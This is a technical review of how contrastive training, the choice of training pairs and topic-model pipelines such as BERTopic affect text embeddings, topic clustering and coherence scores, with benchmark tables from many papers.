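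### Key words and the first principal component

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) studied what changes when a language model becomes an embedding model. They tested eight embedding models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Six were trained contrastively, and two used only a one-word prompt. For each of 10,000 Wikipedia texts, they computed the dot product of the text's vector with every token's vector in the original language model, as if predicting the next token, and listed the tokens with the highest products.

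One text was about a video game released on several consoles in November 2003. Raw states matched some related tokens but mostly words such as "and" and "the". The embedding models' vectors matched words such as "game" and "November", and some matched "Nintendo", the maker of two of the consoles, although the text does not contain that word. Nie and colleagues compared the two prompt-only models with contrastively trained versions. They found that training reduced the share of each text's own tokens that its vector matched, but increased the variety of tokens matched across the collection. One would expect this if training favours words that distinguish texts from each other.

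Another of their examples suggests that these words tend to be about topic unless an instruction changes the focus. Two sentences described the same film evening, one as enjoyable and one as not, and a third described an enjoyable film on another day. All three vectors matched words such as "movie", and the two sentences with opposite opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the two positive ones. With an instruction to classify emotions, the vectors matched words for joy or sadness instead, and the two positive sentences became slightly more similar than the pair with opposite opinions.

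Nie and colleagues then calculated the principal components of the raw vectors and measured how far training moved the vectors along each one. The vectors moved by far the most along the first component, which mainly boosted uninformative tokens. This component fell sharply in most of the contrastively trained models the paper describes, but rose slightly in GritLM, which had also been trained to generate text. Subtracting a fixed amount of this component from a raw vector was enough to bring key words to the top of the list.

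The calculation by Nie and colleagues is not evidence that raw states contain good topic clusters hidden behind one bad direction. They subtract the same amount of the same direction from every vector, which, like centring, leaves ordinary k-means clusters unchanged. They also measured the average change along each direction, so if training moved medical texts one way and legal texts the other, the two movements would cancel out. The most useful changes for clustering could therefore barely show up in this measurement. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the first component alone does not match the quality of contrastive training.

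The link with key words has proved more useful. *Text2Token* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to predict a text's key words from its vector, without any contrastive loss. The targets were first the text's distinctive nouns, names and adjectives, and then related words to which the original model assigned a high probability for that text but not for texts in general. The paper compared the results with a version of LLM2Vec trained contrastively by pairing each text with itself. Average scores on MTEB's newer English collection were as follows.

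| Model and training | Clustering | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, contrastive (LLM2Vec) | 44.99 | 75.55 |
| Llama-3 8B, all words of the text as targets | 37.76 | 56.27 |
| Llama-3 8B, key words, last token | 51.51 | 72.86 |
| Llama-3 8B, key words, mean pooling | 44.14 | 52.99 |
| Mistral-7B, contrastive (LLM2Vec) | 40.74 | 78.24 |
| Mistral-7B, key words, last token | 49.08 | 73.93 |
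| Mistral-7B, key words, mean pooling | 48.56 | 71.89 |

The last-token versions also used the one-word prompt, so their scores can't be attributed to key-word training alone. With mean pooling and two-way attention, as in LLM2Vec, key-word training raised the score by eight points on Mistral but lowered it slightly on Llama-3. Still, a contrastive loss is clearly not the only way to get topic clusters. Predicting key words directly rewards information about subject matter, whereas pairing a text with itself also rewards anything else that distinguishes it from other texts. The contrastive models remained better at sentence similarity, where finer differences in meaning matter more.

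### Does training make the vectors more even?

If contrastive training rewards uniformity, it should reduce anisotropy. *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022) reports this reduction in two small networks, MPNet and MiniLM, after training on over a billion pairs. The average cosine similarity between random tokens dropped almost to zero in the last layer and changed less in the middle layers. In raw MPNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 55% of the average cosine similarity between occurrences of the same word. After training, the largest share for any coordinate was 0.5%, and it took 209 coordinates to account for half the total.

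Xiao and colleagues also found that tokens in the same sentence moved close together. In the last layer of the trained MPNet, a token's average cosine with the mean of its sentence was 0.83 higher than the cosine between random tokens. The loss applies only to the pooled vector, but the network apparently learns to make each token's state represent the whole sentence. This may be why the choice between mean and last-token pooling matters much less after fine-tuning.

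More recent measurements are less consistent. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), Feng, Ma and colleagues compared versions of Llama after each step of the LLM2Vec conversion, using vectors of single words in context. Contrastive training that paired each text with itself lowered anisotropy. Training on labelled pairs raised it above that of every other version, yet probes generally predicted word properties best from these models' vectors. They also tested whether a probe could tell if a word had the same sense in two sentences. After either kind of contrastive training, the cosine between the word's two vectors was the most reliable input for the probe, ahead of the full vectors placed side by side. Distances between vectors had evidently come to reflect word meaning better, even where anisotropy had increased.

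In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) took a contrastively trained MPNet model and trained it further on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions.

| Version | Anisotropy | Correct definition in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.126 | 55.2% |
| With hard negatives | 0.012 | 65.4% |
| Without hard negatives | 0.166 | 65.7% |

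Hard negatives are deliberately misleading wrong answers, such as a definition with a "not" inserted. Anisotropy fell to almost zero with them and rose without them, but search results improved equally in both cases. The version without them also averaged several layers, so hard negatives were not the only difference. With hard negatives, the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors spread over, barely changed, from 247.0 to 247.2. Mohr and colleagues conclude that training rearranged the vectors within the space they already occupied. The starting model was already an embedding model, so these results are weak evidence about the first step from raw hidden states.

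The best evidence on which geometric change matters comes from Latin. In *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis* (2026), de la Selle adapted a Latin language model in two ways and tested whether each version could find the Bible verse behind a quotation or allusion in Augustine's *De Trinitate*. One version was trained with InfoNCE on the sentences of *De Trinitate*, with each sentence paired with itself, a batch size of 32 and a temperature of 0.05. The other learned to rebuild damaged sentences from their vectors, using about 184,000 sentences by early Christian writers.

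| Measure | Raw | Contrastive | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random pairs | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Uniformity (lower is more even) | −2.08 | −2.89 | −1.28 |
| Alignment of true matches (lower is closer) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Margin of true matches over random pairs, in standard deviations | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Correct verse ranked first | 42% | 61% | 40% |

Contrastive training moved the true matches further apart, which is unsurprising because they were never training pairs. But it moved unrelated texts apart much more, so the margin between the two nearly doubled. Rebuilding moved all the texts closer together, including the true matches, and did not improve search. Across eight models, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.90 with search accuracy, compared with −0.62 for anisotropy. Two models had the same anisotropy, 0.60, but were at opposite ends of the accuracy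 ranking.

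## Choosing the training pairs: which kinds produce topic clusters

The evidence suggests that a model's clusters depend partly on its training pairs, but less than we would expect if a contrastive loss rewarded only what paired texts share. In the best controlled comparison, pairs that carry no information about topic produce about half of the improvement over raw states, apparently because almost any contrastive training reduces the distortions in those states. The rest comes from better pairs, more data and possibly some overlap between the training data and the benchmark.

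### Kinds of pairs

| Pair | Example | What the two texts share |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | One sentence, processed twice with different random noise | Everything |
| Entailed sentence | "Two surgeons are operating on a patient" and "Doctors are treating someone" | The scene, usually the style |
| Crops | Two passages from the same abstract | Subject, author and style |
| Title and body | A headline and its article | Subject and some words |
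| Question and answer | A question about side effects and a reply to it | Subject, often not the form |

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) popularized making positive pairs from two noisy copies of the same sentence. The noise comes from dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, here 10%. Processing a sentence twice therefore gives two slightly different vectors, which form the pair. Gao and colleagues trained BERT this way on a million Wikipedia sentences. On a sentence similarity test, the correlation with human ratings was 82.5 with dropout, 71.1 without it, and 43.6 when both copies had the same values set to zero.

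Gao and colleagues trained a second version on datasets in which people read a sentence and wrote one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. They used the true (entailed) sentence as the partner, and adding the false one as a hard negative raised the correlation from 84.9 to 86.2. Such negatives could harm topic clustering, because a sentence and its contradiction usually describe the same kind of scene.

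Crops are often used to train search models. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced the search model Contriever, found that random crops are a strong alternative to an older method that pairs a span of text with the words around it.

The other two kinds of pair are abundant on the web. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced the E5 model family in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*. They collected about 1.3 billion pairs, including Reddit posts with comments, Stack Exchange questions with answers, paper titles with abstracts, and papers with the papers they cite. They trained a first model on all of these pairs, used it to rank each text's partner against a million random passages, and kept the roughly 270 million pairs whose partner ranked in the top two. This filter favours pairs that match much more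 closely than two texts on the same broad topic.

### The benchmark scores of 2022

In 2022, Muennighoff and colleagues published clustering averages that are often cited as evidence about training pairs. The averages are now mainly of historical interest, but they cover an unusual range of pair types.

| Model | Starting network | Training pairs | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | None | 30.12 |
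| SimCSE, unsupervised | BERT | Copies | 29.04 |
| LaBSE | BERT | Translations | 29.55 |
| SimCSE, supervised | BERT | Entailed sentences | 33.43 |
| SPECTER | SciBERT | Papers and their citations | 34.06 |
| Contriever | BERT | Crops, then web searches with relevant passages | 41.10 |
| MPNet | MPNet | Over a billion pairs from many sources | 43.69 |

The order roughly fits the idea that the best pairs share a subject and little else. Translations, like copies, share nearly all their meaning, and LaBSE, which is trained on them, clusters no better than raw BERT. But the models also differ in starting network, amount of data, batch size and number of training stages, so we can't tell from the table how much the pairs contributed.

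The Contriever score of 41.10 reflects training on labelled data as well as crops. Contriever was proposed as a way to train on crops without labels, but the model file that Muennighoff and colleagues list was tuned further on MS MARCO, a large labelled collection of web searches and relevant passages. They correctly place it among the supervised models.

Two families of models in the same benchmark allow closer comparisons. SGPT models are GPT-style networks in which training changed less than 0.1% of the parameters. At 125 million parameters, the version trained on entailed sentences scored 30.95 and the one trained on MS MARCO scored 35.79. At 5.8 billion, the scores were 36.98 and 40.35. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the entailment data are too narrow, which makes the vectors incoherent on topics not covered in training. Among models built from Google's T5, however, those tuned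 on entailed sentences scored slightly higher at every size than those tuned on MS MARCO. At the largest size, the scores were 43.71 for entailed sentences and 42.42 for MS MARCO. The T5 entailment models had also gone through an earlier round of training, which may have provided the breadth that the entailment data lack.

The benefit of training pairs can be limited to one kind of text, as SPECTER shows. It scored 44.75 on arXiv titles with abstracts, nearly ten points above BERT, and came within 0.1 points of MPNet on the bioRxiv equivalent. On Reddit titles it scored 24.13, three points below raw BERT. Training on citation pairs evidently helped the network separate scientific subjects but not forum posts. SPECTER was also initialised from SciBERT, which was already specialised in scientific text, so some of the difference between its scientific and Reddit results may predate the citation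 pairs.

### Why copies do not favour topic

The four-text example shows why SimCSE's copies could improve sentence similarity so much while barely changing topic clusters. Suppose we pair each centred text with an exact copy of itself, use the other three texts as negatives, and set the temperature to 0.5 again.

| Size of style value | Loss | K-means, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | Style |
| 1 | 0.25 | Tie |
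| 0.3 | 0.57 | Topic |
| 0 | 0.71 | Topic |

The loss is lowest when topic and style are equally large, because both help distinguish a text from the other three and swapping them leaves the formula unchanged. Removing style entirely makes the topic clusters perfect, but it raises the loss above that of the original vectors because each text then has the same vector as one of its negatives.

Training on copies therefore pushes these vectors towards the same square that whitening produces. This improves topic clustering if style dominates at the start and worsens it if topic does. SimCSE's results also vary by dataset. It scored 2.5 to 5.2 points lower than raw BERT on five of the six preprint datasets and 4.9 points higher on Reddit titles.

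Real texts also differ in many small details, such as whether a passage gives a date. For the squared contrastive loss described earlier, a property's variance in the best vectors equals the share of pairs that agree on it minus the share that disagree. The following results use invented agreement percentages.

| Pairs | Agree on topic | Agree on style | Agree on a detail | Variance of topic, style, detail |
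|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Crops | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| Question and answer | 90% | 60% | 50% | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |

When the two texts in a training pair are copies, every detail counts as much as topic, and a real text has hundreds of details. Pairing crops of the same document removes the details that vary within it but can't separate topic from style. Separating the two requires pairs whose texts differ in style, as a question and its answer often do, or training texts that all have the same style.

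### Copies and crops in the same network

In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) compared two kinds of training pairs while keeping almost everything else the same, including the loss, batch size and texts. They trained three networks on 24,347 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. For crops, they paired two different two-sentence passages from the same abstract. For copies, they processed one such passage twice with different dropout. The scores below are average V-measures over five MTEB datasets of titles with abstracts or posts.

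| Network | Raw | Copies | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| BERT | 32.3 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| RoBERTa | 21.9 | 35.4 | 36.8 |

Crops did better than copies in all three networks, but training on copies accounts for most of the gain. On the same datasets, the MPNet embedding model trained on over a billion pairs averages 42.8, which is 15.4 points above raw MPNet. Training on copies accounts for 7.3 of those points, and switching to crops adds another 3.0. The remaining 5.1 points reflect better pairs, far more data and any overlap between those data and the benchmark, and this experiment does not separate these effects.

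Training on copies also brought the three networks to almost the same score, although the scores of their raw states were more than ten points apart. We would expect this if such training mainly corrects distortions specific to each network, such as a few directions of very high variance. RoBERTa's states needed the most correction and BERT's the least. The abstracts may also have helped, because their styles are so similar that style was of little use for telling them apart.

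Gao and colleagues had found the opposite, with crops doing much worse than copies. They measured only sentence similarity, and their crops were single sentences with 10 to 30% cut off, whereas González-Márquez and colleagues used separate passages. The type of crop is a more likely reason for the reversal than the choice of test, because González-Márquez and colleagues found crops better on sentence similarity too.

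Scores on MTEB stopped rising after about 100 batches, or 6,400 pairs, which took roughly a minute on one GPU. Another test measured accuracy as how often the most common label among a text's ten nearest neighbours matched its own. Training on Reddit posts raised accuracy on the ICLR abstracts by 14.7 points, and training on the abstracts themselves added only 5.3 more. Most of the gain evidently comes from learning to represent whole texts, whatever they are about.

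People who want to cluster one particular collection can train on that collection without labels. González-Márquez and colleagues did this for six collections, again judging each text by its neighbours. Average accuracy was 46.5% for raw MPNet, 49.1% after training on copies and 55.8% after training on crops, compared with 59.5% for the MPNet embedding model. They also trained a plain table of word vectors on crops, with no attention layers and no earlier language model training. It came within 3.5 points of the MPNet version trained on crops. So a model that ignores word order can group texts better than the raw states of a pretrained network if it has trained on crops from the same collection, though this one did much worse on other collections.

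### Why copies helped larger language models

*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against dismissing copies. It converted four next-token models into embedding models by first letting every token attend to the whole text, then training the network to use this wider view by predicting masked tokens, and finally training it contrastively on copies. The table below shows clustering scores on MTEB's original 11 datasets. The last column is for models trained on about 1.5 million labelled pairs after the masked-token step, without the copies.

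| Model | Raw, causal attention | After masked-token training | After training on copies | Labelled pairs instead of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 28.02 | 31.83 | 37.45 | 43.57 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.85 | 35.31 | 40.83 | 45.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.82 | 40.06 | 40.63 | 45.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.84 | 39.74 | 41.99 | 46.45 |

Training on copies added 0.6 points to Mistral's score, 2.3 to Llama-3's and more than five to the scores of two other models, whereas BERT had lost a point on the same benchmark. The training texts can't explain the difference, since BehnamGhader and colleagues used a subset of the Wikipedia sentences that SimCSE used.

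They raised the dropout rate from 10% to 30% because 10% had worked less well in early experiments. More noise makes the copies less alike, so the details it removes become less useful for matching them. This could favour broad properties such as topic, but no published test varies the rate and measures clustering. For BERT, Gao and colleagues found that a rate of 20% was slightly worse than 10% on sentence similarity, and 50% was much worse.

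The starting vectors are a better explanation. Among the four models, those with lower scores after masked-token training gained more from copies, just as RoBERTa gained more than BERT. But a low starting score is not enough by itself, because raw BERT scores lower than any of them. The larger models probably also contain more information about subject matter that training can bring out. On MTEB's classification tests, raw BERT scores 61.66 and raw LLaMA-2-7B scores 69.05.

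Instructions may also contribute. BehnamGhader and colleagues put a task description before each text, such as a request to identify the topic or theme of Reddit posts. They left the instruction's tokens out of the average, but later tokens could still attend to them. The raw models received the same instructions, so these alone can't explain the gain from training. But it also means the raw models' scores are for hidden states computed with an instruction.

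*LLM2IR* (2026) reports much worse results for copies. In its search tests with the first version of Mistral-7B, training on copies scored 17.0 on a collection of scientific claims, while training on crops scored 72.2. Crops also scored far higher on six other collections. However, BehnamGhader and colleagues trained a later Mistral model on copies and reached 68.67 on the scientific claims. Copies can therefore work on such networks, but the result seems to depend on the rest of the training method, perhaps the masked-token step or the higher dropout rate. These search scores don't directly measure topic clustering.

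Labelled pairs made the copies redundant. When BehnamGhader and colleagues trained on both, the average clustering score was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than with labelled pairs alone. The benefit of the labelled pairs was also very uneven:

| Dataset | LLaMA-2, copies | LLaMA-2, labelled pairs | Mistral, copies | Mistral, labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, titles and abstracts | 47.81 | 43.14 | 47.56 | 42.81 |
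| bioRxiv, titles and abstracts | 38.12 | 35.88 | 36.14 | 34.27 |
| Reddit, titles | 42.84 | 61.10 | 41.83 | 60.24 |
| Stack Exchange, titles | 65.12 | 67.98 | 67.34 | 70.73 |
| Twenty Newsgroups, titles | 30.76 | 51.04 | 30.26 | 52.18 |

The labelled pairs came mostly from search and question answering, where at least one of the two texts is often short. Training on them improved the grouping of newsgroup titles by about 20 points but worsened the grouping of full abstracts. SPECTER showed the reverse pattern, and in both cases the gains were largest on texts that resembled the training pairs. The model with the best average score may therefore not be the best one for clustering long scientific texts.

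### Are negatives necessary?

InfoNCE needs negatives because a network trained only to pull partners together could give every text the same vector. *Non-contrastive sentence representations via self-supervision* (Farina and Pappadopulo, 2023) tested two losses from image research that avoid this without negatives.

Barlow Twins works on coordinates. For a batch of pairs, let ρ(i, j) be the correlation between coordinate i of the first members and coordinate j of their partners. The loss is

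Σ (1 − ρ(i, i))² + λ Σ ρ(i, j)²,

where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j and λ is a positive weight. The first term makes partners agree on each coordinate. The second stops different coordinates from carrying the same information. If every text had the same vector, no coordinate would vary and there would be nothing to correlate. VICReg, the other loss, pulls partners together directly, penalises coordinates whose spread falls below a set level, and discourages correlations between coordinates. Both losses resemble a training-time version of whitening, except that they act on an extra set of layers that Farina and Pappadopulo discard after training.

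| Loss and pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| SimCSE, copies | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| VICReg, copies | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| VICReg, shuffled words | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Barlow Twins, copies | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Barlow Twins, shuffled words | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| Barlow Twins, simplified sentences | – | 33.5 |
| Barlow Twins, entailed sentences | – | 36.8 |

These MTEB clustering averages show that topic clusters do not require negatives. VICReg beat SimCSE on both networks, and Barlow Twins beat it on RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score moved by about three points when the loss changed and the pairs were copies, but by almost nine when the pairs changed and the loss was Barlow Twins. This is good evidence that the pairs matter more than the choice among these losses, although Farina and Pappadopulo chose the training settings by sentence similarity, and other settings might suit clustering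 better.

SimCSE's score for BERT is 30.5 here and 29.04 in the original benchmark. Farina and Pappadopulo left out a final layer that Gao and colleagues used only during training. This choice alone determines whether SimCSE appears slightly better or slightly worse than raw BERT, so the 29.04 score does not show that copies harm clustering.

Embeddings also don't need to be evenly spread to cluster well. Barlow Twins with entailed sentences produced the best clusters, but its vectors were about as unevenly spread as those of raw RoBERTa. They scored −0.12 and −0.16 on the uniformity measure, where lower is more even, while SimCSE scored −2.59. A large offset shared by all the vectors could produce a score like −0.12 without affecting k-means.

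### Overlap between training data and the benchmark

Many embedding models train on several of the sources that MTEB uses for its clustering texts. E5 and its successor, described in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024), both train on Reddit, Stack Exchange and scientific papers. González-Márquez and colleagues note that the MPNet model's training data include arXiv and Stack Exchange texts.

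None of these descriptions mentions training directly on the cluster labels, but the pairs can reveal them indirectly. A Reddit comment appears in the same subreddit as its post, so both texts in a post-comment pair always have the same benchmark label, while most negatives come from other subreddits. This rewards the network for encoding anything typical of a subreddit, including its slang and in-jokes. Stack Exchange answers likewise appear on the same site as their questions.

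Muennighoff and colleagues ignored such overlap because it was hard to control, and expected its effect to be insignificant when averaged over enough datasets. This expectation is less convincing for clustering, where the 11 datasets come from only six sources and several are standard training material.

Comparing Contriever with MPNet gives a rough idea of how much the choice of training pairs affects topic clustering. Contriever's training pairs, which come from text crops and web searches, are not designed to match a post with its subreddit or a question with its site.

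| Dataset | BERT | Contriever | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, titles and abstracts | 35.19 | 42.61 | 48.38 |
| Reddit, titles | 27.24 | 54.89 | 54.82 |
| Stack Exchange, titles | 43.58 | 63.15 | 53.80 |
| Twenty Newsgroups, titles | 23.35 | 46.82 | 49.74 |

Contriever matches MPNet on Reddit and is far ahead of it on Stack Exchange, so most of the improvement over BERT on forum titles can't depend on training with forum pairs. On arXiv, overlap between training and test texts may explain part of MPNet's lead. Raw language models have probably seen some test texts too, since BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that the original training data of LLaMA-2 and Mistral may include benchmark texts. The safest test is a collection published after every model in the comparison was trained.

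### Current embedding models

BehnamGhader and colleagues reproduced a list from MTEB's public ranking as of March 2024. Among the ten highest-ranked models, the commercial model voyage-lite-02-instruct had the best clustering average, 52.42, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 49.01. Both scores are well above the 43.69 that MPNet had reached two years earlier on the same 11 datasets.

For newer models, the best comparison uses the bioRxiv, medRxiv and Twenty Newsgroups titles from Zhang and colleagues' tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B, released in 2025, averages 49.5 on these three sets. The 2022 scores average 23.9 for raw BERT and 39.2 for MPNet, and the Mistral model that BehnamGhader and colleagues trained on labelled pairs averages 39.7. Qwen3-Embedding-8B leads MPNet by about nine points on the preprint titles and 13 on the newsgroups, so its lead is not confined to one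 source. But it is also far larger than MPNet, so the lead can't be credited to its training pairs alone.

Public leaderboards for 2025 and 2026 models often use MTEB's newer and partly easier set of English clustering datasets, so their averages can't fairly be ranked against scores on the original 11 datasets. A fair comparison has to report the dataset version and the exact instruction along with the score.

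## From vectors to named topics: what topic-model tools add

Clustering assigns each text to a group, and topic-model tools add a description of what each group is about. These tools also process the vectors before clustering them, which can compensate for weak vectors or undo the advantage of good ones. The usual score for the topics, coherence, depends only loosely on whether the documents are in the right groups, and raw hidden states often do well on it.

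### The BERTopic pipeline

The best-known of these tools is the one that Grootendorst introduced in *BERTopic* (2022). It works in four steps.

1. Compute one vector per document.
2. Reduce the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP.
3. Cluster the reduced vectors with HDBSCAN, which chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Name each cluster by words that are frequent inside it and rare outside.

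*A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) reports that the default model for the first step is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small contrastively trained network. Grootendorst allows any other model trained on semantic similarity. But the software also accepts raw hidden states, and several of the comparisons below use them.

UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours (15 by default). It then arranges the texts in a smaller space, usually with five dimensions, pulling linked texts together and pushing the others apart. This resembles a contrastive loss in which the positive pairs are texts whose vectors were already close. UMAP therefore sharpens whatever grouping the vectors already have, whether by topic or by style.

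HDBSCAN looks for dense regions. Call the distance from a text to its m-th nearest neighbour its core distance. HDBSCAN replaces the distance between texts a and b with

max(core(a), core(b), ‖a − b‖),

which moves texts in sparse regions away from everything else. It then gradually lowers the distance at which two texts count as connected, and watches how the collection breaks into groups. It ignores groups below a minimum size and keeps those that last longest as the threshold falls. Texts outside these groups get no topic and count as noise.

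Suppose each text in the four-text example stands for 25 nearly identical ones. The 15 nearest neighbours of each text are then all near-copies of it, so UMAP's links form four separate groups. HDBSCAN should therefore find the same four clusters as k-means with k = 4, with medicine and law each split in two. If the user asks for fewer topics, BERTopic repeatedly merges the least common topic with the one whose words are most similar. Medical abstracts and medical chats share many words, so this step could merge them into one topic based on their words rather than their vectors.

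### What UMAP and HDBSCAN can hide

UMAP favours close neighbours, so it can turn a gradual transition between subjects into a gap. *A Multiscale Geometric Method for Capturing Relational Topic Alignment* (2025) linked similar topics into a network to follow how they changed over time. BERTopic's topics had the highest coherence but fell into six disconnected groups, while topics from LDA, an older method based on word counts, formed a single connected network.

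HDBSCAN can also produce far more topics than a person would and leave many documents unassigned. In *TopiCLEAR*, Fujita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) ran BERTopic on 18,806 posts from Twenty Newsgroups, a dataset with 20 labels. BERTopic found 323 topics on average and classed 37.6% of the posts as noise. They scored the result by ARI and by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is similar to V-measure but corrects for chance.

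| Method | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, 20 topics | 0.378 | 0.212 |
| BERTopic, about 323 topics | 0.404 | 0.028 |
| TopiCLEAR, 20 topics | 0.588 | 0.401 |

BERTopic and TopiCLEAR used the same all-MiniLM-L6-v2 vectors, so the large difference between them comes from the later steps. BERTopic's ARI is especially low because ARI counts pairs, and with hundreds of small clusters, two posts from one newsgroup rarely end up together. The comparison favours TopiCLEAR, which received the true number of topics. Some of BERTopic's 323 topics may also be sensible subdivisions of a newsgroup. Leaving documents unassigned as noise is harder to defend if the user wants every document sorted, and scoring only the remaining documents would leave out many of the difficult ones.

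TopiCLEAR reduces the vectors with PCA, clusters them, and treats the clusters as labels. It finds the directions that best separate these clusters, clusters again in those directions, and repeats. With k-means, this raised AMI from 0.553 to 0.600. But the method cannot check whether the initial clusters group texts by topic, so if they group texts by style, repeating these steps should reinforce that grouping.

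### Naming a cluster

BERTopic names clusters with a class-based version of TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives high weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in others. It joins all documents in a cluster c into one long document and gives each word t the weight

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t)),

where tf(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, tf(t) is its total count in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster.

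Suppose every cluster has 1,000 words. The medical cluster contains "the" 60 times and "patient" 20 times. Every other cluster also contains "the" 60 times, but none of them contains "patient".

| Word | Weight with 2 clusters | Weight with 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| the | 60 × log(1 + 1000/120) = 134.0 | 60 × log(1 + 1000/6000) = 9.2 |
| patient | 20 × log(1 + 1000/20) = 78.6 | 20 × log(1 + 1000/20) = 78.6 |

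The formula works as intended with 100 clusters, but with two, "the" gets the highest weight. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps all weights positive, so even a word that is equally common in every cluster keeps some weight. People therefore often remove very common words before applying the formula.

Removing common words can hide why a cluster exists. Pronouns and question words are some of the best evidence of style, and lists of common words usually include them. If a cluster consists of short questions, the remaining words describe whatever the questions are about, so the cluster looks like a topic.

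### What coherence measures

Without labels, researchers usually judge topics by their highest-weighted words, often the top ten. Wu, Nguyen and Luu (2024), in *A Survey on Neural Topic Models*, describe the two most common coherence scores. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares how often two words x and y occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y).

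The probabilities come from counts in a reference collection, usually within a sliding window of text. If two words each occur in 1% of the windows and occur together in 0.5%, their NPMI is 0.74. If they were independent, it would be 0. A topic's score is the average over pairs of its top words. To compute the other score, C_V, researchers list each top word's NPMI with all the top words and compare these lists by cosine similarity. They often add a diversity score, which falls when several topics share top words.

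The documents' cluster assignments don't appear in any of these formulas and affect the score only through the choice of top words. Suppose a collection has 100 medical and 100 legal documents. Ten medical words occur once in every medical document, and ten legal words once in every legal document. A poor algorithm puts 60 medical and 40 legal documents in cluster A and the rest in cluster B. In cluster A, each medical word occurs 60 times and each legal word 40 times, so class-based TF-IDF ranks the ten medical words first. In cluster B, it ranks the ten legal words first. These lists are the same as those from a perfect grouping, so they get the same coherence, but the V-measure is only 0.03.

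Fujita and colleagues tested this on real texts by randomly reassigning a growing share of documents, up to 80%. A good score should fall steadily as that share grows, so the rank correlation between the two should be near −1.

| Collection | C_V | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Newsgroups | −0.992 | −0.995 |
| News headlines | 0.453 | −0.978 |
| Reddit comments | −0.260 | −0.995 |
| Tweets | −0.905 | −0.995 |

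On the longer newsgroup posts, coherence fell as the grouping got worse, and it did so less consistently on tweets. On news headlines, it tended to rise instead. Even where the rank correlation is strong, the coherence score may change very little, because rank correlation ignores the size of changes.

### One pipeline with different vectors

In *Is Neural Topic Modelling Better than Clustering?*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2022) compared different vectors in the same pipeline. They replaced HDBSCAN with k-means so that they could set the number of topics and assign every document to one topic. They used 16,309 newsgroup posts, 8,355 very short scientific texts (M10) and 2,225 BBC News articles. The table gives C_V without UMAP, averaged over five topic counts ranging from the true number of categories to 100.

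| Vectors | Twenty Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (no vectors) | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| RoBERTa, raw | 0.464 | 0.480 | 0.646 |
| BERT, raw | 0.649 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.658 | 0.742 | 0.719 |
| SimCSE from RoBERTa, copies | 0.682 | 0.726 | 0.700 |
| SimCSE from BERT, copies | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.722 |
| SimCSE from BERT, entailed sentences | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.720 |

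Contrastive training raised RoBERTa's score by 0.22 on the newsgroups and 0.25 on M10, even when each training pair was only a text and its copy. It raised BERT's score by less than 0.05 on every collection. This fits the earlier evidence that such training corrects distortions specific to each network, and that RoBERTa's raw states need more correction. UMAP raised RoBERTa's newsgroup score from 0.464 to 0.522 and BERT's from 0.649 to 0.671.

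The rule for choosing topic words mattered about as much as the vectors. Zhang, Fang and colleagues compared four rules on the newsgroups, using 30 topics and the same SimCSE vectors each time.

| Rule for weighting a word | C_V | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the cluster | 0.555 | 0.442 |
| TF-IDF within the cluster | 0.626 | 0.508 |
| TF-IDF in the collection × frequency in the cluster | 0.551 | 0.438 |
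| TF-IDF in the collection × rarity across clusters | 0.702 | 0.689 |

Rarity across clusters is log(K / k(t)), where K is the number of clusters and k(t) is the number that contain word t. A word that occurs in every cluster gets a weight of zero. With this rule, the list for a cluster about vehicles included "brake" and "tire", while plain frequency added "good", "make" and "year". The best rule scored 0.15 higher than the worst, more than three times the difference between raw BERT and SimCSE trained on copies. A researcher who changed both the vectors and the rule could easily attribute a change in score to the wrong one.

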